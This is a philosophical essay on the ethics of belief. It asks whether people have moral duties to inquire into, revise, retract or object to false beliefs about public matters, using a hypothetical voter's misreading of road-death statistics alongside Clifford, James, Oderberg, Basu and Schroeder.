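# The moral obligation to be less wrong: duties to correct false beliefs about public matters

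## What it means to be wrong about a public matter, and what could be owed

The ethics of belief is the branch of philosophy that asks whether people can do wrong in what they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) places it where epistemology (the study of knowledge and evidence), ethics, the philosophy of mind and psychology meet. The field takes its name from an 1877 essay by the English mathematician W. K. Clifford. People vote, campaign, teach and broadcast based on their beliefs about policies, dangers and accusations, and some of those beliefs are false. One question in the field is whether people have a moral duty to correct such beliefs, and whether that duty is heavier for someone with a large audience. The phrase "less wrong", also the name of a web forum on rationality, suggests a modest form of the duty, which is that people should perhaps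 try to make fewer errors, since nobody can be right about everything.

Mara, a hypothetical voter, lives in a country that will soon hold a national vote on speed limits. She sees a table of road deaths in districts that lowered their limits, with 340 deaths in the left column and 400 in the right. She does not read the column headings and assumes that the earlier year is on the left, as it usually is, so she concludes that lower limits raised road deaths. The later year is actually on the left, so deaths fell from 400 to 340, and in this example the lower limits caused the fall. In the first version of the case, Mara votes but tells nobody what she thinks. In the second, she has told forty colleagues. In the third, she has told the million listeners of a podcast she hosts.

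### False beliefs and unjustified beliefs

Mara's belief is both false and unjustified. It is false because it does not match the facts, and it would be false however carefully she had formed it. It is unjustified because she holds it on insufficient evidence, and that would be so even if it turned out to be true. Spencer Case explains in an introductory essay, *The Ethics of Belief*, that evidence is whatever information bears on whether a belief is likely to be true. Small changes to the story give all four combinations of true or false and justified or unjustified.

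| | Belief false | Belief true |
|---|---|---|
| Belief unjustified | Mara skips the headings and reads a fall in deaths as a rise. | Mara skips the headings, but these districts are unusual, and across the country the limits did raise deaths. |
| Belief justified | The statistics office printed the headings the wrong way round, and Mara reads them with care. | Deaths rose because of the limits, the table and other good evidence show it, and Mara reads them with care. |

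Clifford describes a shipowner who talks himself into trusting a doubtful ship. If the ship happens to arrive, his belief is true but unjustified. In *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, Wrenn imagines a case where the justified belief is false. The law requires a milk seller to have true beliefs about when his milk expires, but pranksters have changed the labels. His evidence indicates that the milk expires in ten days, but it actually expires in a week, and he cannot believe both.

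Like the milk seller, people cannot recognize a belief as false while they still hold it, so nobody can directly follow the instruction "correct your false beliefs." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a scale of duties about belief. At one end, a duty applies whenever the facts are a certain way, whether or not the person can tell. At the other, it applies only if she knows that they are. Many positions lie between, such as that the duty applies if she is in a position to know. Mara was in a position to know because the headings were on the page, but she was not in the case of the misprinted table.

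### Public matters

Mara's belief concerns a public matter, which is a question whose answer bears on collective decisions, on many people's safety, or on the public standing of a person or group. Speed limits meet the first two criteria. This idea is close to the American philosopher John Dewey's 1927 definition of the public as everyone affected by the indirect consequences of other people's dealings so much that those consequences must be systematically managed. *The Public in Dewey's The Public and Its Problems* (emptywheel, 2020) gives the example of a neighbour's ugly fence that lowers property values. If it affects a large enough group, putting it up is a public act.

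American courts have also needed a test, because the First Amendment gives special protection to speech on matters of public concern. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court included anything of "political, social, or other concern to the community" and any subject of legitimate news interest, but acknowledged that the boundaries are not well defined. The news-interest part is broader than the definition given here, since it might cover a film star's divorce even though no collective decision depends on it.

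A credit report is a good borderline case. In 1976 the agency Dun & Bradstreet told five subscribers that a construction firm, Greenmoss Builders, had filed for bankruptcy. A seventeen-year-old student whom the agency paid to review court filings had mistaken a former employee's bankruptcy for the firm's, and the agency skipped its routine check with the firm. In 1985 the U.S. Supreme Court found that the report concerned no public issue, since it served only the agency and its customers, and the five recipients could not pass it on. The firm's solvency is not a public matter under the definition either, but the reason is that it matters chiefly to those who do business with the firm. If the firm had been halfway through building the state's bridges, its solvency would have been a public matter even though only five subscribers received the report.

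*The Duty to Object* (Lackey 2018) gives the other case. Someone at a departmental gathering says that a colleague plagiarised a crucial passage in his book, and a listener knows that this is only a rumour. Although few people hear the claim, it concerns a public matter, because whether an author stole a passage affects his standing with everyone who reads him or might employ him.

Neither verdict depends on the size of the audience, and audience size should stay out of the definition of a public matter. If a large audience made a matter public, the claim that public matters bring heavier duties would already include the claim that large audiences do, and nobody could test the second claim separately. False statements about private matters can also do harm. In the credit case, the jury awarded Greenmoss $50,000 in compensatory or presumed damages and $300,000 in punitive damages.

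### Doing wrong and deserving blame

A person can do wrong without deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John harmed her for no good reason, so his act was wrong, but his ignorance may excuse him from blame. If a sign above the button read "Caution: activates treadmill" and John never looked at it, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers think that blameworthy ignorance is at most a partial excuse.

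The column headings play the same role in Mara's case as the sign. If her side wins the vote and people die on faster roads, she cannot defend herself just by saying she did not know. If the table was misprinted, she has a far better defence. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, find little disagreement that a blameless factual mistake excuses the person who acts on it. Philosophers do dispute whether such a mistake also removes the obligation, so that Mara, misled by the misprint, did nothing wrong at all rather than voting wrongly with an excuse.

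An example from Wrenn favours the latter answer. Kidnappers make Jack choose which of two six-chamber revolvers they will fire at him once. One holds five bullets and the other holds one. Jack doesn't know that they will fire the fifth chamber, which is the only empty one in the first gun and the only loaded one in the second. Wrenn argues that Jack ought to take the gun with one bullet, although it will kill him, because people ought to do what is best on the information they have. By that reasoning, the Mara with the misprint voted as she should have, and nobody breaches a duty by holding a false belief that fits the evidence. Someone who judges acts by their actual consequences will say instead that she acted wrongly but deserves no blame. Only on this second view can falsity alone make an act wrong.

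Bad evidence does not always excuse what a person does. The philosopher Gideon Rosen describes a man named Dorfman who wants to poison his wife and buys arsenic from a chemist notorious for selling sugar under that name. This time the powder really is arsenic, and she dies. Dorfman had no good reason to trust the chemist, so he did not know that he was giving his wife poison, but he is as blameworthy as if he had known.

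### Moral duties and epistemic duties

Suppose now that Mara lives abroad, has no vote, tells nobody and never thinks about speed limits again. Her belief is still faulty, because her evidence does not support it. A duty that comes purely from considerations of evidence and truth is called an epistemic duty. A moral duty comes from such things as harm to others, fairness and people's rights. Self-interest can also give someone a reason to believe something, and that reason can conflict with both kinds of duty. A cancer patient who has read that confident patients survive more often has a reason to be confident, regardless of what his scans show.

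The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs Clifford's reasoning in three steps: people have an epistemic obligation to possess sufficient evidence for their beliefs; they have a moral obligation to uphold their epistemic obligations; so they have a moral obligation to possess sufficient evidence. The second step turns an epistemic duty into a moral one, and it needs its own argument.

Wrenn thinks that no separate epistemic duties exist, and that what look like epistemic duties are moral duties about thinking. Whenever evidence seems to demand a belief, he argues, morality demands it too, though other moral considerations can outweigh that demand. Lackey, by contrast, imagines knowing that a colleague relies on an inaccurate data set when the error is unlikely to have practical or moral consequences. The colleague would still be right to feel let down on learning that Lackey had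 kept quiet, and Lackey takes this as a sign that an epistemic duty can exist without a moral basis. The example supports her view less clearly than she suggests, because the colleague might be disappointed by ordinary unhelpfulness, which is a small moral failing. Ichikawa (2024) treats the question of whether epistemic duties are separate from moral ones as one of the central ones in the field.

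### Perfect and imperfect duties

A perfect duty binds on every occasion. In Lackey's example, someone who promises to visit Rose in hospital on Tuesday does not keep that promise by visiting George on Tuesday or Rose on Thursday. An imperfect duty leaves room to choose when and how to fulfil it. Someone can fulfil a duty of charity by giving $200 a month to Oxfam or $500 twice a year to Habitat for Humanity. Having this choice is different from having an excuse. Someone who cannot visit Rose because of a flood still apologises to her, whereas Lackey cannot recall ending a day feeling guilty about the false statements she left uncorrected on a train.

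Circumstances can turn an imperfect duty into a perfect one. If a neighbour will die within fifteen minutes unless he gets $50, and only one person can give it to him, that person may not send the money to Oxfam instead. An older way to distinguish the two kinds of duty is by whether a particular person can claim the act as a right. On that test, it would matter that Mara's forty colleagues are identifiable people who heard the claim from her.

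The distinction is also useful in epistemology. Mark Nelson argues that evidence can forbid beliefs but never require one, because any piece of evidence supports endlessly many beliefs. Stapleford (2013), in *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, concedes that we may have no duty to add any particular belief, but replies that we could still have imperfect duties on Kant's model. If he is right, Mara might owe some effort to be well informed without owing anyone an opinion about speed limits.

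### Four duties

"Correct" is an elastic word, and there are at least four things that Mara might have to do.

A duty of inquiry is a duty to look for and weigh evidence before or while holding a belief. It can apply to someone who has not yet formed a belief. A month before the vote, Mara has no opinion on speed limits, so she has nothing to revise or take back, and nobody has told her anything false. But if she means to vote, she may already have a duty to read about the subject. Following the evidence she already has does not guarantee that she has met this duty. *Justification, Responsibility, and a Duty to Acquire Evidence* defends the view that a belief can fit the believer's evidence, and so be justified, even though the believer has failed in a separate duty to get more.

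Suppose next that in version one a friend points to the column headings. The friend is right, so Mara has nothing to object to. She needs no more evidence and has told nobody what she believed, so she only has to change her mind. This is the duty to revise, which requires people to change their own beliefs when the evidence turns against them. Doubts about whether people control their beliefs threaten this duty most directly, because revising is a change in belief, while inquiring, retracting and objecting are actions.

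The duty to retract is a duty to tell people that a claim one made to them was false. Suppose that Mara, in version two, finds the mistake herself and accepts it at once. Her belief is now correct, but forty people still believe what she told them. The duty could arise even if she had been careful and the statistics office had made the mistake. Someone could also fulfill the duty and still have failed earlier by not checking the claim. About a week after its report on Greenmoss, Dun & Bradstreet sent the five subscribers a corrective notice. Greenmoss sued anyway and won, and the notice did not change the fact that the agency had failed to check its report.

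Finally, one of the forty colleagues may have read the table properly. He was never wrong about speed limits, so he has nothing to retract, but he stayed silent when Mara claimed that lower limits kill. He may have had a duty to object, which is a duty to speak up against another person's false or unwarranted claim. Lackey counts any assertion made in a conversation to correct the record as an objection, even if the speaker knows that nobody is likely to accept it.

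Retracting and objecting both serve what philosophers call the epistemic commons, the shared stock of beliefs, evidence and trusted practices on which everyone draws. Case credits Hrishikesh Joshi with developing the concept. Some people can affect that stock much more than others. In *Celebrity, Democracy, and Epistemic Power*, Archer, Cawston and colleagues define epistemic power as the ability to influence what others think, believe and know, and to enable or disable other people's influence. As a podcaster, Mara has both abilities, since she can persuade her listeners and can give a guest a hearing or dismiss him as a crank. A person can have such power without deserving it, as when a chemistry professor uses his title to lend weight to his views on cancer treatment. Whether having this power adds to what Mara owes is a separate question.

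"Holding a false belief creates a duty to correct it" is therefore several claims, and in most of them something other than the false belief triggers the duty. A person can have a duty to inquire before she believes anything about the matter. Mara can owe a retraction only if she said something, and she can still owe it after she has stopped believing what she said. An objection responds to someone else's claim. Only the duty to revise requires that the person still hold the belief, and even then she can respond only to the evidence against it. Someone could consistently hold that Mara the podcaster must correct herself on air and that Mara the silent voter owes nobody anything. Someone else could hold that the silent voter must check the table before she votes, but that her colleague was free to say nothing.

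## Whether a careless belief wrongs other people

Clifford takes the strictest view of what the silent Mara owes. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he argues that people do wrong merely by believing something without enough evidence, and he begins with two cases.

Clifford describes a shipowner who is about to send an old ship to sea with emigrants on board. He knows that it has often needed repairs, and people have suggested to him that it may not be seaworthy. Instead of ordering an expensive overhaul, he reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, decides to trust Providence to protect the families, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes that it is safe. It sinks, and he collects the insurance money. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths despite his sincerity, because he had no right to his belief on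 the evidence he had.

The other case is set on an island where some people follow a religion that rejects original sin and eternal punishment. A rumour spreads that its teachers twist the law to take children from their guardians, and even steal children and hide them. A group of men form a society to stir up the public, publish grave accusations against respected citizens and try to ruin them professionally. The uproar leads to an official commission, which finds the accused innocent. The agitators could easily have found the same evidence if they had looked. They too were sincere, but their neighbours no longer think of them as honourable men.

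Mara is more like the agitators than like the shipowner, who suppressed his doubts, because she never had any. Like the agitators, she overlooked evidence she could easily have found, although they were prejudiced and she was only hasty.

Clifford then supposes instead that the ship arrives safely and that a more careful investigation shows the accused to be guilty. He thinks the owner and the agitators are exactly as guilty as before and have only escaped being found out, because their guilt depends on how they came by their beliefs. He is therefore condemning unjustified belief rather than false belief. By his standard, Mara does wrong if she skips the headings, even if she happens to be right about the country as a whole, but not if she reads a table carefully and is misled by a misprint.

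### Clifford's argument

Few people would defend the shipowner. Clifford's general conclusion is much harder to accept: it is "wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence." His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Every real belief guides action, either at once or later.
2. Even a trivial belief prepares a person to accept others like it.
3. Beliefs are common property, because they enter the stock of words and ideas that other people use and inherit.
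4. Believing without enough evidence makes a person credulous, and credulity spreads.
5. So every belief without enough evidence does other people some harm or puts them at some risk.
6. So believing without enough evidence is always wrong.

### Can belief and action be judged apart?

One objection is that the shipowner was wrong only to send the ship, whatever he believed. A man who is certain that his ship is sound can still have her examined before he risks other people's lives. Clifford agrees that someone who cannot shake off a belief can still choose whether to act on it, so strong conviction never excuses anyone from investigating. But he thinks that judging the action is not enough, because someone who already holds a strong belief cannot investigate it as fairly as someone in doubt, and because a belief with no influence on action is not really a belief.

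The point about bias is plausible, but it applies to more than careless beliefs. A strong belief formed on excellent evidence would also bias a later investigation, and Clifford himself says that wanting to believe something has the same effect. The owner can also easily keep his bias out of the investigation by hiring a surveyor who shares neither his belief nor his financial interest. If he follows the surveyor's advice, it is hard to see how his private confidence wrongs the passengers.

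Brogaard (2014), in *Wide-Scope Requirements and the Ethics of Belief*, argues that beliefs alone do not make people act, because action also requires a desire. She imagines a dean who envies a successful younger colleague and so comes to believe, mistakenly, that flaws in the colleague's record disqualify her from tenure. The dean denies her tenure, and she never finds another permanent job. Brogaard thinks we blame the dean for lacking evidence only because the dean acted on the belief. If a stronger desire had held the dean back, the belief would have been odd but not immoral. She concludes that morality restricts combinations of beliefs and desires, so the dean must give up either the belief or the overriding desire to act on it.

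This works less well for Mara. Her false belief combines with a desire to save lives on the roads, which she should not give up. She can only drop the belief or refrain from acting on it, perhaps by not voting. Many people who are wrong about policy have good aims like hers, and for them a restriction on combining the belief with the desire is close to a restriction on the belief itself. This is harder to see in the dean's case because envy is worth getting rid of anyway.

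Clifford's claim about action is therefore reasonable for beliefs that people are likely to act on. It gives him less reason to criticize Mara in the case where she lives abroad and has no vote. He might reply that she is storing the belief for later use. She could move home and act on it, but that risk is remote.

### Common property

Clifford calls our words, phrases and ways of thinking "common property", an inheritance that each generation should pass on enlarged and purified. This is an early version of the epistemic commons. He compares someone who believes without evidence to someone who risks bringing a plague on his family and neighbours for a sweet fruit. He applies this to labourers talking in the village alehouse as well as to statesmen.

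A belief enters the common stock only if other people can pick it up. Clifford partly admits this, since he writes of the beliefs of everyone "who has speech of his fellows." If Mara tells forty colleagues what she believes, she has clearly added to the stock. If she stays silent she has not, though she might still let her view slip in conversation or pass it on to her children. So this part of the argument is much stronger against careless statements than against careless beliefs.

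George H. Smith, in *Do We Have a Moral Obligation to be Rational?*, objects to the idea of a "duty to mankind". He argues that society cannot create language or anything else, and that people have obligations only to particular individuals, whose rights they must respect. He adds that inherited ideas include theories of persecution as well as toleration, so nobody should treat all of them as sacred, though he acknowledges that Clifford would want to discard the bad ones.

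Smith's objection about individuals is weaker than it might seem. The emigrants were individuals, and so were the citizens whom the agitators accused. Someone who pollutes a shared well wrongs each person who drinks from it, whether or not "society" is also a victim. Smith could reply that the agitators wronged the accused by publishing, not by believing, but that reply depends on whether belief and action can be judged separately. His objection does rule out a duty whose breach harms nobody in particular. Smith thinks that if there is any duty to be rational, people owe it to themselves.

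### Whether credulity spreads

Smith's best example is a lonely old woman who believes that her cats understand everything she says. He cannot see how her belief affects the fate of mankind, and he thinks it may be kinder to leave her alone.

Clifford argues that believing for bad reasons does damage even if the belief is true or never leads to action. Each time people do it, he says, they weaken their ability to doubt and to weigh evidence. He compares this to theft. Stealing money from someone who will not miss it may do no direct harm, but it makes the thief dishonest, and a society full of thieves cannot last. Similarly, he thinks, a society that loses the habit of testing what it hears will fall back into savagery. Credulity also encourages lying. If a man does not care whether his beliefs are true, his friends will learn to tell him what he wants to hear.

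Clifford's point about lying is plausible for public matters, since a politician whose supporters never check anything has less reason to be accurate. But the point is about a widespread habit of carelessness. Clifford needs to show that every careless belief contributes to that habit, and he offers no evidence that it does. People often seem to be careful about some subjects and careless about others. An accountant who believes her horoscope, for example, may still keep accurate books.

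A defender of Clifford could suggest that the damage happens because people have to lower their standards of evidence to hold on to a poorly supported belief, and then accept other beliefs by those lower standards. If a friend points out the column headings and Mara insists that nobody needs to read headings, she will probably misread other tables too. But if she made a simple slip and would correct it at once, she has not lowered any standard. This explanation fits people who are attached to their beliefs, as the shipowner was, better than it fits people who are merely hasty.

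### From important beliefs to all beliefs

Clifford explains that he condemned the shipowner and the agitators because their beliefs mattered greatly to other people. He extends the verdict to all beliefs because, he says, no belief is entirely without effect on mankind. This is the weakest step in the argument. Even if every belief had some effect, it would not follow that every careless belief was wrong, because it is permissible to impose very small risks on other people. Driving to the shops puts pedestrians at some risk, and hardly anyone thinks it is always wrong.

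Brogaard makes a similar criticism. On her reconstruction, Clifford reasons that beliefs without enough evidence are likely to be false, that false beliefs can cause harm, and that people should try not to cause harm. She then imagines an evil doctor with brain cancer who invents a harmless cure, uses it on himself and keeps it secret. Damage from his tumour makes him believe the drug is a slow poison. He pours it into New York's water supply and saves thousands of lives. Brogaard argues that if possible harm were enough to forbid such beliefs, possible benefit would be enough to require them, which is absurd.

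The parallel is not quite fair, because the doctor does good only because he is trying to do harm, and people with ordinary intentions cannot expect their mistakes to turn out so well. Brogaard's reconstruction also includes a premise that Clifford does not need, since a belief can rest on too little evidence and still be more likely true than false. But she is right that a risk of harm does not justify a ban without exceptions.

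The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's three-step version of the argument relies instead on a general moral obligation to meet one's epistemic obligations. Brogaard objects with the case of a journalist who has strong evidence that the Tea Party, an American political movement, would damage the country if it gained too much support. A former friend who supports the movement has invented a machine that detects beliefs. He threatens to kill her three-year-old daughter unless the journalist suppresses her belief about the movement, so morally she should suppress it.

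As it stands, the example does not contradict Clifford's rule, which forbids believing without enough evidence but does not require anyone to believe what the evidence supports. It would contradict the rule if the friend demanded that she believe, against her evidence, that the movement is harmless, since she should do that too if she can. The rule therefore has exceptions, but it could still be a duty that stronger considerations sometimes outweigh, like the duty not to lie. Brogaard dismisses duties of this kind as uninformative, because lying is also permissible when no moral consideration overrules it. That seems wrong, since a lie needs a justification and telling the truth usually does not.

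*Epistemic and Moral Obligation Regarding Believing* finds no reason to think people have a general moral duty not to believe things without enough evidence, even a duty that can be outweighed. But it holds that failing to think properly about a claim that is neither clearly true nor clearly false is always a reason for moral blame.

Someone who defends Clifford only on public matters can give up his claim about all beliefs and set aside the example of the cats. The answers to public questions matter to other people by definition, but not every person's belief about them does. The shipowner's belief settled whether the ship sailed, while Mara's belief, if she stays silent, affects one vote among many. Clifford's argument still implies that people should not rely on careless beliefs when others bear the risk, and that how serious the wrong is depends on what the believer is likely to do.

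### James on questions that evidence cannot settle

The American philosopher William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), gives the best-known reply to Clifford. He points out that knowing the truth and avoiding error are different aims. A person who believed nothing would make no errors but would also know nothing. He compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers that it is better to stay out of battle forever than to risk a single wound. This is a problem for anyone whose only aim is to be less wrong, because Mara could become less wrong about speed limits by having no opinion on them.

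James limits his argument to choices between two hypotheses that are live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both hypotheses have some appeal for the person choosing. It is forced if there is no way to avoid it. Choosing between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, since one can stay at home. A choice is momentous only if the opportunity is unique, the stakes are significant and the decision cannot be reversed. An invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole is momentous, because another is unlikely to come. When evidence cannot settle such a choice, James thinks that our feelings may and must decide it. He argues that leaving the question open is also a decision based on feeling and carries the same risk of missing the truth. His main example is religious faith.

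The shipowner's choice was live and forced, and it may have been momentous for his business, but an inspection could have settled it. The headings could likewise have settled Mara's question, and a fair inquiry could have settled the agitators' charges. James claims a right to believe "at our own risk", but the shipowner's belief put his passengers at risk. James also concedes that people should wait for evidence on almost all scientific questions, and that even in ordinary life they seldom need to act so urgently that a false belief is better than none.

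Clifford says that people who have to act before the evidence is in often have a duty to act on probabilities that do not yet justify belief. Mara may therefore vote for the side that seems somewhat more likely to be right, as long as she does not convince herself that the matter is certain.

James's argument is stronger for beliefs that help to make themselves true. He says a few robbers can loot a whole train of brave passengers because the robbers can count on each other, while each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone. If the passengers all believed that the others would rise with them, they would rise, and nobody would try to rob trains. Similarly, whether a town gets through a drought on voluntary water rationing may depend on whether people trust their neighbours to take part, and those who wait for proof may prevent the cooperation they are waiting to see. Even here, a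 mistake can hurt others, since a passenger who wrongly expects support may get the man next to him shot. Mara's belief is different, because believing that lower speed limits kill people cannot make it true.

James also notes that his listeners believe in molecules and democracy mainly because those opinions have prestige. Clifford lets people rely on a speaker when they have reasonable grounds to think that the speaker knows the subject and is telling the truth, so believing chemists about molecules can meet his standard. Smith describes a medieval serf who works fourteen hours a day, cannot read, and believes what his priest teaches him, and thinks it elitist to condemn him. If the serf had good reason to trust the priest, he may not have broken Clifford's rule. If he had none, Clifford would still put some of the blame on those who taught him to fear doubt. Clifford is less sympathetic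 to a man who is too busy to study a question, and thinks he should not hold a belief about it.

### Is there a duty to believe only the truth?

Unlike Clifford's argument, David Oderberg's *Is There a Right to be Wrong?* (2000) treats falsity itself as the problem. Oderberg argues that truth is a basic good, comparable to health and friendship, and that people have a duty to believe only what is true. He holds that nobody has a right to a false belief, even an involuntary one, though he grants that people often deserve no blame for their false beliefs because there are limits to what they can know.

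Oderberg accepts a right not to be coerced into believing something, but this differs from a moral right to hold a false belief. According to Leif Wenar, having a right of a certain kind to do something implies having no conclusive reason of that kind against doing it. A moral right to a false belief would then imply that there is no conclusive moral reason against holding it, which Oderberg denies. A right against coercion is a claim on other people. Mara could have it even if she ought not to believe what she does, so the police could not force her to change her mind. The duty is hard to establish, but once Oderberg has it, his conclusion follows easily, because nobody can be morally free to do what they have a duty not to do.

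The comparison with health does not obviously help him. Health is good, but someone who catches flu despite taking precautions has not broken a duty. At most, the value of health supports a duty to look after it. The equivalent for truth would be a duty to take care over one's beliefs, which is much closer to Clifford's view.

A more serious objection is that a duty to believe only the truth can conflict with following the evidence. Mara could comply only by disbelieving the misprinted table, an official source she has good reason to trust. The philosopher Richard Feldman, quoted in *Feldman on the Epistemic Value of Truth*, holds that someone who forms many rational but false beliefs is doing well epistemically, and that someone who irrationally believes many truths is not. Oderberg can reply that Mara has an excuse, but if she read the table with care and believed what it showed, it is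 hard to say what she should have done instead. As *Beauty is Truth, Truth Beauty* points out, all of us have some false beliefs, so if Oderberg is right, everyone is breaching this duty all the time without knowing which of their beliefs breach it.

A comparison in Smith's essay supports a standard that depends on the evidence. Medieval scholars such as Thomas Aquinas had false beliefs about the heavens, but those beliefs were reasonable on the evidence available. Aquinas also believed that obstinate heretics should be put to death, and Smith judges him more harshly for this because Christians had been making the case for toleration for centuries. Oderberg could agree that Aquinas deserved blame only for his view about heretics. But he would still have to say that Aquinas breached a duty by believing the best astronomy of his day, and it is unclear what that claim adds.

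Even if the duty exists, showing that Mara owes it to other people requires a further argument. If truth is good for her in the way that her health is, her mistake is mainly her own loss. It wrongs others only if it affects them, and Clifford's argument about risk is the natural way to show that it does.

### Beliefs about other people

Basu (2018), in *Beliefs That Wrong*, defends a more personal kind of duty. She thinks people can wrong someone simply by what they believe about that person. In one of her examples, Mark, who has an alcohol problem, has been sober for eight months. He manages not to drink at a reception, but a visiting speaker spills wine on his sleeve. At home, his partner Maria smells the wine, and he sees from her face that she thinks he has started drinking again. It seems reasonable for him to want an apology for what she believes, even if she has said and done nothing.

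Basu has other examples in which the believer will never act on the belief. Jake, a security guard who hates the shop he works for, sees Jada leaving and comes to believe that she stole the purse she is carrying. He does nothing, because he does not care whether people steal from his employer. If he wrongs her, he does so by believing this about her. The view that beliefs can wrong people also avoids Smith's objection to duties to "mankind", since the person wronged is a particular person.

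Schroeder (2018) argues in *When Beliefs Wrong* that beliefs wrong people only when they falsely diminish them, by making what a person does, or could do, seem worse or smaller than it really is. Suppose, for example, that a human resources manager suspects a young married applicant of wanting the job only for its maternity benefits. He wrongs her if the suspicion is false but not if it is true, although he may still be at fault for believing it on such weak evidence. Schroeder compares the case where the suspicion is true to that of Gretchen, who knows that Alex is hiding behind one of three closet doors and fires a gun through one of them. Alex happens to be behind another door, but what she did was still wrong given what she knew.

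Schroeder and Clifford therefore disagree about the version of the island story in which the accused are guilty. Clifford finds the agitators just as guilty as in the version where the accused are innocent. On Schroeder's account, the agitators' belief no longer wrongs the accused, although it is still wrong in the way that Gretchen's shot was.

Schroeder thinks beliefs can wrong people partly because believers may act on them, which puts others at risk. He also thinks relationships consist partly of beliefs, so a wife who wrongly suspects her husband of infidelity damages the marriage even if she hides her suspicion. This is convincing for couples, but most people who believe a public accusation have never met the accused. Schroeder agrees that a stranger's belief is less likely to be a serious wrong.

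The main objection is that people in these examples are wronged, but not by the belief itself. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre begin with Basu and Schroeder's joint view that only unjustified beliefs wrong people. Suppose the smell of wine makes Mark's partner go from 10 percent to 80 percent confident that he is drinking, but she stops short of believing it. He would be hurt for the same reason as before, even though her evidence may fully justify the change. A theory about unjustified beliefs cannot explain why he is hurt.

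In some of her work, Basu allows that even a belief that fits the evidence can wrong someone. Enoch and Spectre reply that it is barely coherent to think, "The evidence shows that he is drinking, but I refuse on moral grounds to believe it." Mark probably doesn't want that kind of refusal either. People under false suspicion usually want others to look hard at the evidence and see that they are innocent. Jennifer Saul has also warned that this version of the view could help unfair critics of political correctness. If she is right, that harm would be a moral reason not to believe the view, by its own standards.

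Enoch and Spectre think that the real duties concern conduct closely related to the belief. Maria may owe it to Mark to hear him out, and people may owe it to each other not to stop looking for evidence too soon. *Do Your Homework!* develops this idea into a right. It follows the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that a person has a right when one of their interests is reason enough to place others under a duty. People have a strong interest in how others see them, so others owe them a reasonable amount of inquiry before believing something that would damage their reputations. People who hear a rumour that a colleague once drove drunk, for example, should leave the question open, but they have inquired enough if they receive a video of him driving and announcing that he is too drunk to drive.

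This explains the examples better than Basu's view does. Jake has no good evidence about Jada, and he owed it to her to keep an open mind until he had some. It also explains why careful inquiry can remove the wrong, since nobody would think Jake wronged Jada if he had watched her steal the purse. And people can do what it asks whether or not they control their beliefs.

The same approach covers some beliefs about groups. Enoch and Spectre imagine a party where almost all the guests are white and almost all the staff are not. A white guest assumes that a man who is not white is a waiter. The guest may be right about the party as a whole, but to draw a conclusion about this man he also needs reason to think the man is typical. Ordinary standards of evidence already count against the belief, and Enoch and Spectre add that racist attitudes often explain why someone jumps to it.

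### Policies and accusations

These arguments lead to different conclusions for beliefs about policies and beliefs about people. The table uses the limited form of Clifford's argument that survives the objections to it.

| | Mara misreads the table on speed limits | Mara carefully reads a misprinted table | The agitators believe false charges without checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clifford, limited to beliefs that put others at risk | Wrong if she is likely to vote or speak on it | Not wrong | Wrong |
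| Oderberg | Wrong | Wrong, but she has an excuse | Wrong |
| Schroeder | Wrongs nobody, because it diminishes nobody | Wrongs nobody, because it diminishes nobody | Wrongs the accused |
| *Do Your Homework!* | Does not apply | Does not apply | Wrongs the accused, because the agitators did not inquire enough |

The case for a duty is strong when the belief is an accusation. The accused are particular people with a lot to lose, and anyone about to believe the charge owes them a fair look at the evidence. This applies even to people who will never repeat the charge, although the wrong is much greater if they publish it, as the agitators did.

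The case that a careless belief about policy wrongs other people must rest mainly on Clifford's argument about risk, because Mara's belief is not about anyone in particular and Oderberg's duty is hard to defend. She can avoid the wrong by checking the headings, and perhaps also by not voting or speaking based on what she thinks she read. If she has checked and is still mistaken, only Oderberg's argument counts against her.

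## What the "less wrong" essays say about rationality as a moral duty

Clifford and Oderberg both sort beliefs into those a person may hold and those she may not. The phrase "less wrong" suggests a standard that comes in degrees: Mara does better by moving closer to the truth, even if she never reaches it. The phrase is best known from the LessWrong forum, which opened in 2009. The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many of its early posts, and had been publishing short essays on reasoning on the blog *Overcoming Bias* since 2006. None of those essays alone makes the whole case for a moral duty to correct false beliefs about public matters, and Yudkowsky was wary of calling rationality a duty.

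John Erskine, who taught English at Columbia University, published a related argument in 1915, "The Moral Obligation to Be Intelligent." He complained that the English-speaking world treats goodness and cleverness as rivals. His examples include Charles Kingsley's line advising a girl to be good and leave cleverness to others, and Milton's decision to give Satan a fine mind. Erskine thought that meaning well is not enough and that people are obliged to use what intelligence they have. Mara is the kind of well-meaning person he had in mind. But even people who think hard can end up with false beliefs, so his obligation is closer to a duty of inquiry than to a duty to be right.

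In his 1980s essay "The Relativity of Wrong", Isaac Asimov argued that some mistakes are much bigger than others. He was replying to a student of English literature who had written to tell him that people in every century thought they understood the universe and were always mistaken. Asimov's example was the shape of the earth. The ground would not curve at all on a flat earth and would curve about 8 inches in the first mile on a perfect sphere of the earth's size, while on the real, slightly flattened earth it curves between 7.973 and 8.027 inches. People who thought the earth was a sphere were therefore wrong by only a few hundredths of an inch per mile. Asimov was defending science and drew no conclusion about anyone's duties.

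### How wrong is Mara?

Beliefs about speed limits can be measured with a score that the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The score works for any claim that turns out to be true or false. In its usual form, the Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a person gives to a claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better.

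Mara's claim that lower limits raised road deaths is false, so the outcome is 0. If she gives it a probability of 0.9, her score is 0.9 squared, or 0.81. If a colleague's doubts bring her down to 0.6, her score falls to 0.36. If she then looks at the headings and drops to 0.2, it falls to 0.04.

At 0.6, Mara would still fail a duty to be right, because she still thinks the false claim is more likely than not. But she has already done a good deal under a duty to improve, since she has more than halved her score. She could do this without knowing that her belief was false, as long as she took her colleague's doubts seriously.

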